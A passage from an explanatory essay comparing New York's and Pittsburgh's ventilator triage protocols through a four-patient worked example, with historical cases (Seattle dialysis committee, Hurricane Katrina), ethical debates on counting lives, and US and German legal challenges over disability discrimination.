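- **Essential work.** The patient loses 1 point for working in a high-risk essential job. The category is broad and includes farm workers, cleaners and grocery clerks as well as hospital staff.
- **Deprived neighbourhood.** The patient loses 1 point for living in a neighbourhood that scores 8, 9 or 10 on the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks small areas from 1 to 10 by poverty, schooling, jobs and housing. Staff look up the home address online, which takes less than a minute.

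When two patients tie, the younger one gets the ventilator if the age gap is significant. Otherwise, staff choose at random.

The Pittsburgh team recommends estimating the risk of death with LAPS2, a severity score based on laboratory results and vital signs, because the team found SOFA less accurate for COVID-19 and unfair to Black patients. A planning template from ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service for emergency planners, also rejects SOFA as the main way to allocate scarce equipment.

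Hospitals may rank patients by their exact scores or sort them into red (1–3), orange (4–5) and yellow (6–8) groups. Exact scores use all the information, but small differences in a barely tested score can decide who lives. The formula can also give a score below the scale's minimum of 1, since a nurse from a very poor neighbourhood with the best prognosis would score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

### Four patients and two ventilators

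Suppose a hospital has two free ventilators and four adults who need one. All four are on pressurised oxygen masks, and none has a condition on New York's exclusion list.

Alice, 34, drives a bus and lives in a neighbourhood with a deprivation score of 9. Ben, 71, is retired. Carmen, 52, works in an office. She has advanced cancer, and her doctors expect her to die within a year even if she survives her pneumonia. Dev, 45, is an accountant who works from home. Ben, Carmen and Dev live in neighbourhoods that score below 8.

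Alice's oxygen ratio is 90, for 4 points. She needs norepinephrine at 0.08 to keep up her blood pressure, for 3 points, and her creatinine is 2.4, for 2 points. Her liver, clotting and brain are normal. The SOFA scores are:

| | Alice | Ben | Carmen | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Circulation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kidneys | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Liver | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clotting | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
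| Brain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **SOFA total** | **9** | **5** | **6** | **7** |
| **New York colour** | **Yellow** | **Red** | **Red** | **Red** |

In New York, three red patients, Ben, Carmen and Dev, compete for two ventilators, so each has a two-in-three chance in the lottery. If Ben and Carmen win, Dev waits with a mask, as does Alice, who was not in the lottery. Under the city health department's advice on age, the hospital could instead have given the ventilators to Dev and Carmen and left Ben waiting.

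Alice's category depends partly on her treatment. If her doctor had not yet started norepinephrine, her low blood pressure would have given her 1 point instead of 3. Her total would have been 7, which would have put her in the red category.

For the Pittsburgh protocol, suppose the severity score puts the risk of dying in hospital at 55% for Alice, 35% for Ben, 40% for Carmen and 30% for Dev.

| | Alice | Ben | Carmen | Dev |
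|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to discharge | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Death expected within a year | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Essential worker | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deprived neighbourhood | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Priority score** | **1** | **2** | **6** | **2** |

Alice comes first. Ben and Dev tie on 2, and Dev gets the second ventilator because he is 26 years younger. The two protocols picked entirely different pairs from the same four patients, even though both were applied correctly.

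If nobody survives without a ventilator, Pittsburgh's choice saves an average of 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.15 lives, and New York's lottery saves 1.30. The best possible pair, Ben and Dev, would save 1.35. Pittsburgh's score would have picked them without the two deductions that put Alice first, so the deductions reduce the average number of lives saved by 0.20, a loss the Pittsburgh team would accept for the sake of fairness. The loss would be smaller if the severity score had overstated Alice's risk. These numbers are invented, and others would give different results.

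### Taking a ventilator away

Forty-eight hours later, the New York hospital scores Ben and Carmen again. Ben's score has dropped from 5 to 3, so he is red and keeps his ventilator. Carmen's is still 6, which makes her yellow. Dev is still red and waiting. No blue patient is on a ventilator, so the officer looks for yellow ones and finds only Carmen. Staff take her off the ventilator, give her palliative care and whatever other breathing support they have, and connect Dev, whose score is one point worse than hers.

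Carmen was no sicker than before, but she lost the ventilator because New York requires patients to improve to keep one, and 48 hours may be too short for that. Han and Koch, who worked on the guidelines as task force staff, concluded that these time limits do not suit COVID-19, since studies found that patients typically needed 10 to 14 days on a ventilator.

The 120-hour rule is stricter. If Ben still has 3 points by then, he is blue, like a patient with 15 points. A new patient with Alice's 9 points would be yellow, and the officer could give her Ben's ventilator if no red patient was waiting.

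At the Pittsburgh hospital, Alice and Dev each get a ventilator trial whose length the hospital sets according to the disease, say ten days. On the fourth day Dev has a massive stroke. The triage team may end a trial early after an event this severe, and it ends Dev's. Staff explain the decision to his family before they withdraw the ventilator. They then give it to Ben, who has 2 points, ahead of Carmen, who has 6.

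At the end of a trial, a patient who has improved keeps the ventilator. A patient who has become substantially worse loses it if others are waiting. The framework has no explicit rule for a patient who has stayed the same, so someone as steady as Carmen was in New York would probably keep the ventilator. No patient loses a ventilator just because a new arrival has a better priority score.

### Where a person still judges

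In the table below, "judgment" means that someone has to decide without a formula, "rule" means that the protocol determines the answer, and "forbidden" means that nobody may consider the factor or take the action.

| Decision | New York | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to use the protocol | Judgment, by state authorities | Judgment, by a hospital that is nearly overwhelmed and cannot transfer patients |
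| Refusing a patient outright | Rule for the listed conditions, judgment for "any other conditions" | Forbidden, unless doctors would withhold intensive care in normal times too |
| Estimating the risk of dying now | Rule, with some judgment inside the SOFA score | Rule, once the hospital has chosen a severity score |
| Counting death expected within a year | Forbidden | Judgment, patient by patient, with no list of conditions |
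| Counting job or neighbourhood | Forbidden | Rule, with judgment about whose work is essential |
| Counting age | Forbidden between adults | Judgment, in ties only, about whether the gap is significant |
| Counting race, disability or quality of life | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Choosing freely between equal patients | Forbidden; a lottery decides | Forbidden; age decides, then chance |
| Setting the score that gets a ventilator | Rule | Judgment, at least twice a day, by hospital leaders and triage officers |
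| Taking a ventilator away | Rule at 48 and 120 hours, more judgment later | Judgment about the length of the trial and how much worse the patient is |
| Deciding for one's own patient | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Some of the judgment in New York's protocol is easy to miss because staff make it while working out the score. *Analyzing how the components of the SOFA score change over time* describes measurement of the coma scale as inaccurate and inconsistent between hospitals. The researchers assumed a normal result for every patient who was sedated or had a breathing tube. A doctor who instead scored a deeply sedated patient on his responses under sedation could add 4 points, enough to move him from 8 points, which is yellow, to 12, which is blue.

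The phrase "single organ failure" also needs interpreting. *Older age and post-traumatic organ failure*, a study of injured patients, counts an organ as failing at 3 or 4 points. By that definition, a patient with 4 points for the lungs and 2 for each of four other organs has one failing organ and a total of 12. New York's chart puts this patient in both red and blue, so the officer must choose between the highest priority and none.

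Specialists have been replacing some of this judgment with rules. The original SOFA left doctors to decide how to score a patient on long-term dialysis. The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, sets a fixed kidney score for these patients, according to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress toward a more inclusive and equitable global sepsis assessment framework*.

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wrote a formula for allocating ventilators to adults, but its protocol for patients under 18 does not use a SOFA score at the first assessment. The child's doctor estimates the risk of death by clinical judgment, and the triage officer decides where "moderate" risk ends and "high" risk begins.

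The triage officers have little freedom. At Pittsburgh the officer is an experienced doctor with authority to give ventilators and take them away, but may not use "principles or beliefs that are not included in this document." An officer who learns that Ben is his disabled wife's only carer must ignore this. Patients and families can appeal, but not on the ground that the framework is wrong.

In New York the officer never has direct contact with the patient and works only from the data that the treating doctor sends. Unlike the sentry at the wire, the officer sees only a score, and the treating doctor may not decide. If Carmen's doctor is convinced on the second day that she is about to improve, the 48-hour chart has no place for that opinion. The Pittsburgh triage team would have to consider it, because every reassessment includes the treating doctor's view.

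## Why did medicine prefer written rules to a doctor's free judgment?

New York's planners deliberately barred the doctor who knew Carmen from making the decision about her ventilator. Two American cases show what a written rule is meant to prevent. In one, people had months to think, and in the other they had hours.

### Seattle, 1961

In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner and his colleagues put a U-shaped plastic tube into a patient's arm so that a machine could clean the patient's blood repeatedly. People with kidney failure could now live for years, at a cost of about $15,000 a year each. When the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962, it had room for 12 patients, but 60 needed a place, according to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*.

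Two committees shared the choice (Scribner, 2002). Doctors decided who was medically and psychiatrically suitable, and seven anonymous citizens then chose among the remaining candidates. In *Life* magazine, Alexander (1962) described the seven as a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. The doctors gave the citizens no guidelines, and one doctor later said, "We really dumped it on them."

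The members listed what they would weigh: age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. They considered only residents of Washington State, reasoning that state taxes had paid for the research. That rule eliminated their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. They had two places for five candidates. The banker suggested first ruling out a housewife from Walla Walla because she could not afford to move to Seattle. Someone praised a chemist and an accountant for their education. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church. The labor leader said that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The members chose the businessman and an aircraft worker who had six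 children.

The committee members were conscientious, and several told Alexander that they doubted their right to choose. But each candidate's chances depended on who else was on the list that month and on how well his doctor wrote up his case. Alexander remarked that a man hoping for a place should have many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few others were ill. The kidney doctor Christopher Blagg later estimated that the committee accepted 60 of the 80 candidates it saw between 1962 and 1967, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*.

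### New Orleans, 2005

On 30 August 2005, the day after Hurricane Katrina struck, floodwater began to surround Memorial Medical Center. The hospital had a 246-page emergency plan, which did not cover a complete power failure or an evacuation through flooded streets. The journalist Sheri Fink reconstructed what followed from records and dozens of interviews.

At a meeting that day, according to Fink (2009), the head of the medical department suggested evacuating patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last, since they had the "least to lose". The other doctors agreed. A do-not-resuscitate order means only that staff should not try to revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped, not that the patient is dying. Nobody thought the decision was important, because they expected rescuers to empty the hospital within hours.

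The backup generators failed that night. In the morning, staff sorted more than 100 patients into three groups and taped a number to each patient's chest. The 3s, who would leave last, were patients whom doctors judged very ill or who had do-not-resuscitate orders. The doctors and nurses had little training in triage and followed no protocol. One woman tried to cancel her mother's order and was told that no doctor was available to do it. Another family carried their 82-year-old mother, whose order was more than a decade old, past the doctors and onto an airboat.

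Fink found that at least 17 patients were injected with morphine, a sedative or both while helicopters were finally emptying the building. Several were almost certainly not near death, according to staff who had treated them and an internist who reviewed their charts. Emmett Everett, a paralysed man of 61 who weighed 380 pounds, was one of the 3s. He had no do-not-resuscitate order and had fed himself breakfast that morning. Staff concluded that nobody could carry him out, but several people who ran the evacuation told Fink that they had never heard of him and would have found a way. State agents arrested a doctor and two nurses over four of the deaths. The doctor maintains that she was relieving patients' pain, and a grand jury declined to indict her.

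Any protocol might have broken down after three days of heat and hardly any sleep. The doctors also had a rough rule that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders went last, but they had invented it in one meeting and nobody had checked whether it made sense. Han and Koch explain that New York's planners refused to consider these orders because they apply only to resuscitation.

*Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster* (2008), an account of New York's first draft guidelines, reports that health workers at many of the public presentations worried about the arrests in New Orleans. It describes planning as a duty, because without guidelines the decisions fall to exhausted front-line staff.

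### What planners wanted from a rule

Planners wanted above all to save the most lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* calculates this for patients who will all die without a ventilator. Ten ventilators save eight people on average if they go to patients with an 80% chance of survival, and two if they go to patients with a 20% chance. The length of treatment also matters, because three patients who each need a ventilator for two weeks can share one in the time a single patient would use it for six.

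If some patients might survive without a ventilator, it should go to the patient whose chances it improves most. Suppose it would raise one patient's chance of survival from 70% to 90% and another's from 10% to 60%. The sicker patient should get it, even though the healthier one is more likely to survive. A doctor at the bedside cannot make this comparison alone, because it requires figures for patients she is not treating.

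The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law made an exception to the goal of saving the most people. It rejected taking ventilators from long-term users in nursing homes, even though this might have saved more people, because doing so would have sacrificed disabled people based on others' opinions of their quality of life.

Planners also wanted doctors to treat similar patients the same way. The task force called it unacceptable for one hospital to take patients off ventilators while similar patients survived in the hospital next door. But Governor Andrew Cuomo never activated the guidelines after COVID-19 reached New York, and told reporters that the state had "no protocol". *Vent*, Mills's history of the guidelines, describes how hospitals made their own arrangements. The emergency department at NYU Langone told its doctors that they had "sole discretion" over whom to put on a ventilator,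 though the hospital later said that it had avoided rationing.

Written criteria do not guarantee consistency either. *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* describes a trial run of the Ontario protocol that New York had adapted. Two triage officers disagreed in many cases, and the arbitrator sided with the same officer 95.7% of the time. Better training might have fixed this disagreement. But the officers said that in about a fifth of cases the data did not give them a clear picture of the patient, which training cannot fix.

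Another aim was openness, because the public has to live with the results. In 2011 the task force held 13 focus groups around the state, and it invited comments online. Mills reports that the groups included older people, parents, rural residents, members of minorities and people with serious illnesses. Public comment led the task force to remove the exclusion of dialysis patients, which had drawn more protest than anything else in the 2007 draft.

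The consultation had large gaps, however. Mills found that few New Yorkers outside the health professions commented on the draft and disabled members of the public had very little input. Anyone can read the rule, but it is much harder to find out why its authors chose it. The health department had discarded its records of the early debates, so Mills relied on copies that Fink had obtained years before. Tia Powell, who directed the task force during the first draft, told her that privacy had allowed people with strongly different views to speak freely.

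Having a separate triage officer lets the treating doctor keep advocating for her patient without also having to decide against him. The officer, an experienced clinician, knows how many ventilators are free and applies one standard to everyone. The task force also wanted hospitals to hide patients' identities from the officer. It saw this distance as a safeguard, though Heyns, who wanted a human being to consider each killing afresh, would probably see it as a defect.

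The surgeon on the Seattle committee told Alexander that he slept better after a committee case than after deciding about a patient of his own, and was glad to know the candidates only by number. But the housewife on the committee wished she could meet them, because it was so hard to judge a person "from a sheet of paper".

Separating the roles is also supposed to spare staff distress, but it may only move that distress to the triage team. In a Dutch simulation with real triage teams, *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* found that the work could distress team members. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, from Washington State, found that members were reluctant to stop thinking about the individual patient even when their task was to be fair to the whole population.

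### Would people have agreed to the rule in advance?

Another justification for the rule is that people would accept it if they did not know whether they would fall ill, or how badly. The idea owes much to the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing their society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it.

The philosopher Taurek (1977), who otherwise thought that the number of lives should not count, imagined islanders who own a boat together in *Should the Numbers Count?* As Pomona College's notes on the paper explain, it makes sense for them to tell the captain always to rescue the larger group, because that gives each of them the best chance. If a storm will strand five of six islanders in one place and one in another, each has a five-in-six chance of rescue if the captain saves the larger group, compared with one in two if the captain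 tosses a coin.

The same reasoning works for ventilators. If 20 patients would die without a ventilator and only 10 ventilators are available, suppose that half the patients would have an 80% chance of survival with one and half would have a 20% chance. Giving the ventilators to the patients with better chances saves 8 people on average, so a patient who did not know which half she was in would have a 40% chance of living. A lottery saves 5 on average, which gives her a 25% chance.

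But real people are not ignorant in this way. A woman with severe lung disease may already know that she will be among those with a 20% chance. The rule gives her no chance, while a lottery would give her 10%, so she has no selfish reason to agree. Defenders can say that a fair rule is one she would accept if she set aside what she knows about herself. But that is an argument about what she ought to accept, and nobody has asked her or gotten her agreement.

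The veil of ignorance does not necessarily favour the rule that planners wrote, either. New York forbids favouring younger adults over older ones, but people reasoning behind the veil may prefer to save the young. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people online which ventilator policy they would want if they did not know whether they were young or old. In both studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, this question moved people towards saving younger patients, including older participants, who had opposed favouring the young.

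### The methods New York turned down

The task force considered several simpler methods. One was first come, first served, which is how intensive care beds are ordinarily allocated. But it favours people who hear about a pandemic early, can get to a hospital easily and trust doctors. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* adds that it would encourage crowds at hospital doors and might penalise people who fell ill late because they had kept their distance from others.

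A lottery treats every life as equally valuable and leaves no room for prejudice. The task force rejected it as the main method because ventilators would go to patients too sick to benefit, while others who could have recovered would die. It kept the lottery for choosing among patients with about the same chance of recovery.

Leaving the choice to doctors at the bedside had real attractions. Experienced doctors have wisdom that a score lacks, and patients trust them. The task force still turned the idea down, for four reasons:

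- A doctor who must decide against her own patient cannot also do her duty to him.
- Nobody should have to make such choices with no guidance, under the strain of a pandemic.
- Different doctors and hospitals would decide differently, and unconscious bias could creep in.
- Doctors would fear lawsuits and prosecution.

None of these reasons is that doctors predict survival worse than a score does. Most would apply even if every doctor were an excellent judge, because excellent judges can still disagree and have conflicting duties. An Israeli commission took a similar view in *Israeli Position Paper* (Steinberg, Levy-Lahad et al., 2020). It accepted that a country could leave its medical teams free to decide, but clearly preferred that society set the norms in advance, while conceding that no rule can settle every borderline case.

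The public also seems to prefer treating those with the best chances over first come, first served or a lottery. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, a survey of how fair people find various methods, the three scored an average of 5.0, 3.3 and 2.4 respectively. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, a review of many such studies, also found weak support for a lottery and for first come, first served.

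### Should the numbers count?

Taurek rejected the popular aim of saving the most lives. He imagined a supply of a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. He said he would toss a coin, though he did not claim everyone must.

Taurek reasoned that if the five die, each of them loses everything, just as David would, but nobody loses five times as much. In a burning museum it makes sense to save as many equally good paintings as possible, because the values of objects add up. A death is bad for the person who dies, and he thought there was no further standpoint from which five deaths add up to something worse than one. In his view, saving the many fails to show equal concern for everyone, just as saving people in order of IQ or social importance would. If he is right, the planners' arithmetic shares this failing with Seattle's list.

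Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, drew the opposite conclusion from equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm, who observes that someone who tosses a coin to choose between saving one person and saving five behaves just as he would if there were one person on each side. The other four people make no difference to what he does, so it is hard to see how the coin toss respects them.

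Refusing to count lives also leads to puzzles. Suppose it is no better to save Ann than Bob, and no better to save Bob and Cara than Ann. It seems to follow that saving Bob and Cara is no better than saving Bob alone, which is absurd. Taurek could reply that he never ranked these outcomes as better or worse for the world, only for particular people. *Don't Count on Taurek* makes the related argument that his view leads to inconsistent choices.

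Taurek did not object to islanders agreeing on a rule for a boat they own together, and publicly owned ventilators look much like that boat. His argument is strongest in the case of a rescuer who owes nothing to either group and has no agreement with them.

Some people who think that numbers matter still defend lotteries. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor argues that giving people an equal chance also has value, so tossing a coin can be right when the groups are nearly the same size. New York's lottery between patients with 5 and 6 points reflects a similar idea.

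Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist who joined the task force in 2007, wanted a lottery for everyone because it ignores every factor that could improperly influence the choice. Her dissent is recorded in a footnote to the 2015 guidelines. The Seattle committee had seriously discussed drawing straws at its first meeting, and the surgeon was almost ready to vote for it. *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* (Fumagalli, 2021) argues that the arguments for lotteries cover fewer cases than their supporters think, and that treatment should usually go to whoever has the strongest claim.

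In the example with 20 patients, the lottery saves three fewer lives than the score would, assuming the 80% and 20% estimates are right. If the score overstates the risk for some group of patients, the real difference is smaller, and the lottery protects those patients because it ignores the score.

### Is a survival score a hidden judgment of worth?

Disability scholars doubt that planners escaped Seattle's mistake, and some American plans clearly repeated it. Mills cites the legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos, who pointed out that Tennessee's 2016 guidance excluded people with spinal muscular atrophy who needed help with daily activities. Alabama's 2010 criteria gave lower priority to people with intellectual disabilities. The philosopher Joseph Stramondo argues that many protocols depend on assumptions about quality of life, some implicit, although disabled people often rate their own lives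 highly.

Even criteria that mention only medicine drew objections. In 2006 a participant in New York's workgroup warned that ranking people by existing illnesses would disadvantage certain groups most and so would "sort of do value life and social worth". Another said that people the health system had served badly would arrive with chronic conditions that counted against them, and doubted that anyone could make "just plans and programs in an unjust system".

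In practice, triage decisions depend on the criteria. *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* describes a hospital committee that assessed 181 patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. The committee judged seven of the eight patients with cognitive impairment unsuitable for advanced life support, and patients with moderate or severe dependency usually did not receive it. The committee openly considered functional status and quality of life, criteria that New York forbids.

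New York's planners reply that they limited "survival" to the present illness to keep such opinions out. This is a good answer to the charge of valuing lives unequally, but a weaker one to the second participant, because a person's chances of surviving pneumonia this week also reflect years of poor care.

Even so, most disability activists want written standards, according to Mills, because without them hospitals and doctors apply their own, which are often biased. The activists demand a seat on the committees that write the standards. Critics can also challenge a bad rule when it is written down, and several states revised their plans after the protests of 2020.

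### What these reasons take for granted

The case for overriding a doctor's judgment about her own patient depends on scarcity. New York's task force reserved triage for "true scarcity", after hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and stretched their staff. In Israel the rules would apply only once the health ministry declared a shortage, and until then everyone who needed treatment would get it. Scarcity can also come from a lack of money. In 1972 Congress made people with kidney failure eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, and Seattle no longer needed its committee to choose who got dialysis.

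These reasons also assume that patients and staff both want the patients to live. A patient who is refused a ventilator still gets other care, and in New York can be reconsidered if more machines arrive. The wartime doctors who gave scarce penicillin first to soldiers with gonorrhoea also had a rule, but their aim was to return men to duty, and a man with an infected wound had little reason to accept it. Prior agreement needs a common aim too, since people accept a rule in advance because it may one day save them. It is far from obvious that enemies in war could agree to anything similar.

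Finally, people can object to a rule, or prepare for it, only if they know about it. If Memorial had announced before the storm that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders would leave last, the woman who could not find a doctor to cancel her mother's order could have had it cancelled in time.

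## Who can limit, overrule or be sued over a triage rule?

Several American states had published their triage rules before COVID-19 arrived, so disabled people could object before hospitals ran out of ventilators. On 23 March 2020 disability groups complained about Washington State's plan to the Office for Civil Rights, the branch of the federal health department that enforces anti-discrimination law. Groups in Alabama, Kansas, Tennessee, Pennsylvania and other states soon complained about their own states' plans. The groups relied on federal statutes that forbid disability discrimination by state governments and by anyone who receives federal health money, which includes almost every American hospital.

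Five days after the first complaint, the office told states and hospitals that these statutes still applied in an emergency. Nobody could refuse a disabled person care because of stereotypes or a belief that the person's life was worth less. By the end of August four states had changed or withdrawn their plans, and the office had closed its cases against them:

- Alabama took down its 2010 criteria, which had counted against people with intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia.
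- Pennsylvania stopped lowering patients' priority automatically for particular disabilities and required an individual assessment based on objective medical evidence.
- Tennessee dropped its blanket exclusions and told hospitals not to reassign a ventilator that a patient had brought from home.
- Utah also dropped blanket exclusions and stopped counting long-term life expectancy.

Tennessee and Utah also agreed to adjust the SOFA score for some disabled patients. The coma scale used in SOFA gives up to 5 points for speech and only 1 to a patient who makes no sound. A fully alert woman with pneumonia who has never been able to speak gets 11 out of 15, which adds 2 points to her SOFA score. Under New York's rules, that could move her from 7 points, which is red, to 9, which is yellow, although being unable to speak does not make her pneumonia any worse.

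The office let states rank patients by their chances of survival, but it objected to rules that excluded people by diagnosis and wanted doctors to assess each patient individually. Few hospitals openly rationed ventilators, so nobody knows whether the new wording would have changed who got one.

### Appeals and immunity

An appeal inside a hospital has to be quick, because the patient may die during the appeal and nobody else can use a ventilator held in the meantime. Under the Pittsburgh framework, a family can appeal the first decision only by claiming that the triage team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker. If the team takes a ventilator away, the family can appeal to a review committee of at least three people who are independent of the triage team and the treating doctors. The committee decides by majority vote, and its decision is final.

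New York's planners combined limited appeals during the crisis with periodic reviews of past decisions. A family could appeal only on procedural grounds. Carmen's relatives could have complained that the officer overlooked one of her results on the second day, but not that 48 hours is too soon to expect improvement. Reviewers reading many patients' records could have noticed that problem and asked the state to change the rule, though too late to help Carmen.

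People can also challenge a triage decision in court. New York's task force recommended that its guidelines stay voluntary and that the legislature protect people who followed them in good faith from civil and criminal liability. Without such a law, a doctor who took Carmen off her ventilator could show a jury that the decision followed the state's guidelines, but the jury would not have to accept this as a defence.

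In April 2020 the legislature gave hospitals and health workers broader legal protection than the task force had asked for. The Emergency or Disaster Treatment Protection Act shielded them from liability for care affected by the pandemic, whether or not they followed the guidelines. The act made exceptions for gross negligence, recklessness and intentional harm, but a decision that resulted from a shortage of staff or equipment did not count as any of these. Legislators narrowed the act that August and repealed it in April 2021.

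Other states granted some form of immunity during the pandemic. Kentucky, Massachusetts, New Jersey, North Carolina and Wisconsin did so by statute, and the governors of Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois and Michigan did so by executive order. The protection generally covered ordinary negligence and left people liable for worse conduct. Massachusetts also refused immunity to anyone who intended to discriminate, for instance because of a patient's disability.

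New Jersey's statute explicitly protected doctors and hospitals that allocated ventilators, provided that the hospital adopted and followed a policy that met the state's principles. This gave doctors a reason to follow a rule, whereas New York's act protected them whether or not they followed the guidelines. In either state, patients who could not sue for negligence could still bring a federal civil rights claim, which a state cannot block.

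### Germany's highest court demands a rule

In 2020 Germany had no law on triage, and disabled people went to court over the lack of one. Nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that doctors would probably put them last if intensive care beds ran out. In July 2020 the court refused to issue an interim order because no shortage was yet in sight. On 16 December 2021 it ruled in favour of eight of them.

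Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides that nobody may be disadvantaged because of a disability. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the state must not discriminate against disabled people itself and must also protect them from discrimination by others when their lives are at stake and they cannot protect themselves. A patient who needs a ventilator cannot go elsewhere or wait. Parliament had passed no law to protect disabled patients in triage, so the court found that it had violated the constitution.

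The court had to show that the danger was real, and much of its evidence came from doctors. The German Medical Association told the judges that decisions in intensive care could involve "subjective elements" that risked discrimination. DIVI, the intensive care doctors' association, warned that hospitals would often decide ad hoc, without clear criteria. Other experts said that doctors often misjudge disabled people's quality of life, and that medical training does little to correct this.

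DIVI had published recommendations that doctors widely used but did not have to follow. They advised doctors to choose the patients most likely to survive, and treated frailty as a sign that a patient was less likely to do so. To measure frailty, they referred doctors to a scale that had not been designed with disabled people in mind. Someone who needs help washing and dressing can be rated as frail on such a scale even if her heart and lungs are strong.

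The judges did not object to scales in themselves, which they said can help doctors decide quickly and treat patients consistently. They also accepted a patient's chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion, because it does not measure the worth of anyone's life. They rejected life expectancy because it would regularly disadvantage disabled people who have shorter lives, or whose doctors assume they do.

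The court also held that human dignity prohibits weighing one life against another, but does not prevent parliament from setting criteria for sharing out scarce treatment. For the prohibition, it cited its own ruling on a German law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. According to Schuster (2023), *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, the court struck that law down because it violated the passengers' dignity and right to life.

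So the same constitution that bars parliament from authorising the killing of innocent passengers lets it decide which patients get the last ventilators. This gives some support to the view that triage and killing differ in kind. The support is limited because the aircraft ruling protected passengers who had no part in the hijacking but did not extend to the terrorists, who are closer to the enemy soldiers an autonomous weapon might attack.

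Parliament could choose how to protect disabled patients. The court suggested that it could set criteria, require several people to take part in each decision, have doctors record their reasons, or improve doctors' training. The judges said any choice had to take into account that the treating doctors have final responsibility for assessing a patient medically.

### What section 5c required

Parliament responded in late 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, a legal summary, sets out the main requirements:

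- Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. They could not count disability, age or frailty.
- Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- Doctors could not carry out ex post triage.
- Hospitals had to document and report triage decisions.

If the two doctors disagreed, a third specialist joined them, according to Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case study for law students. The law applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so it would not have covered a train crash or a terrorist attack.

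Section 5c would have produced a third result for the four patients competing for two ventilators. New York's lottery picked Ben and Carmen, and Pittsburgh's score picked Alice and Dev. German doctors working from the same estimates would have chosen Dev, who had a 70% chance of surviving, and Ben, who had 65%. They could not have counted Ben's age, 71, against him or given Alice priority for driving a bus. They could have considered Carmen's cancer only as far as it reduced her chance of surviving the pneumonia, which was 60%.

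Germany's Section 5c specified what doctors had to estimate and who could do it, but it contained no score, so two doctors who had examined the patient would have made the estimates using their own judgment. New York's planners instead prescribed a score and kept the triage officer away from the patient.

Schuster points out that age and frailty are difficult to exclude. Doctors overwhelmingly regard both as risk factors for dying in intensive care, so an honest estimate of short-term survival may include them anyway. A doctor who gives an 85-year-old a 30% chance of survival could be following the rule or breaking it, depending on whether she based the figure on his condition or his age, and her notes might not show which.

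The ban on ex post triage may have mattered more than any other part of the law. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a German blog on constitutional law, argued in January 2024 that it made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. Patients in a pandemic arrive over weeks. Once every bed is full, doctors who may not take a bed from one patient to give it to another can choose only when a bed becomes free. This argument is slightly overstated, since several patients may be waiting when that happens, but patients who cannot breathe cannot wait long. Most beds would therefore go to whoever came first, and more people could die if later patients had better chances of survival.

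### The doctors' victory in 2025

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c, arguing mainly that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation.

The conscience claim failed because the fourteen doctors had referred only to their general work in intensive care. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that treatment decisions can in principle affect a doctor's conscience, but it held that a doctor making this claim must point to specific decisions.

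The occupational claim succeeded. The court held that a doctor's freedom of occupation includes choosing a treatment and deciding how to carry it out, and that section 5c restricted this freedom. A restriction can still be lawful if it rests on a valid law, so the judges asked whether the federal parliament had the power to pass section 5c.

The judges found that the federation did not have the power to enact section 5c. Under the Basic Law, the 16 German states legislate on anything that the constitution does not assign to the federation. The federation can legislate against infectious diseases, but the court held that section 5c dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did nothing to fight one, according to the German Disability Council's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. Two of the eight judges dissented.

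The court issued the order on 23 September 2025 and published it on 4 November. Its operative sentence declares section 5c incompatible with occupational freedom and void (*Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette). The annulment is retroactive, so in law section 5c never took effect.

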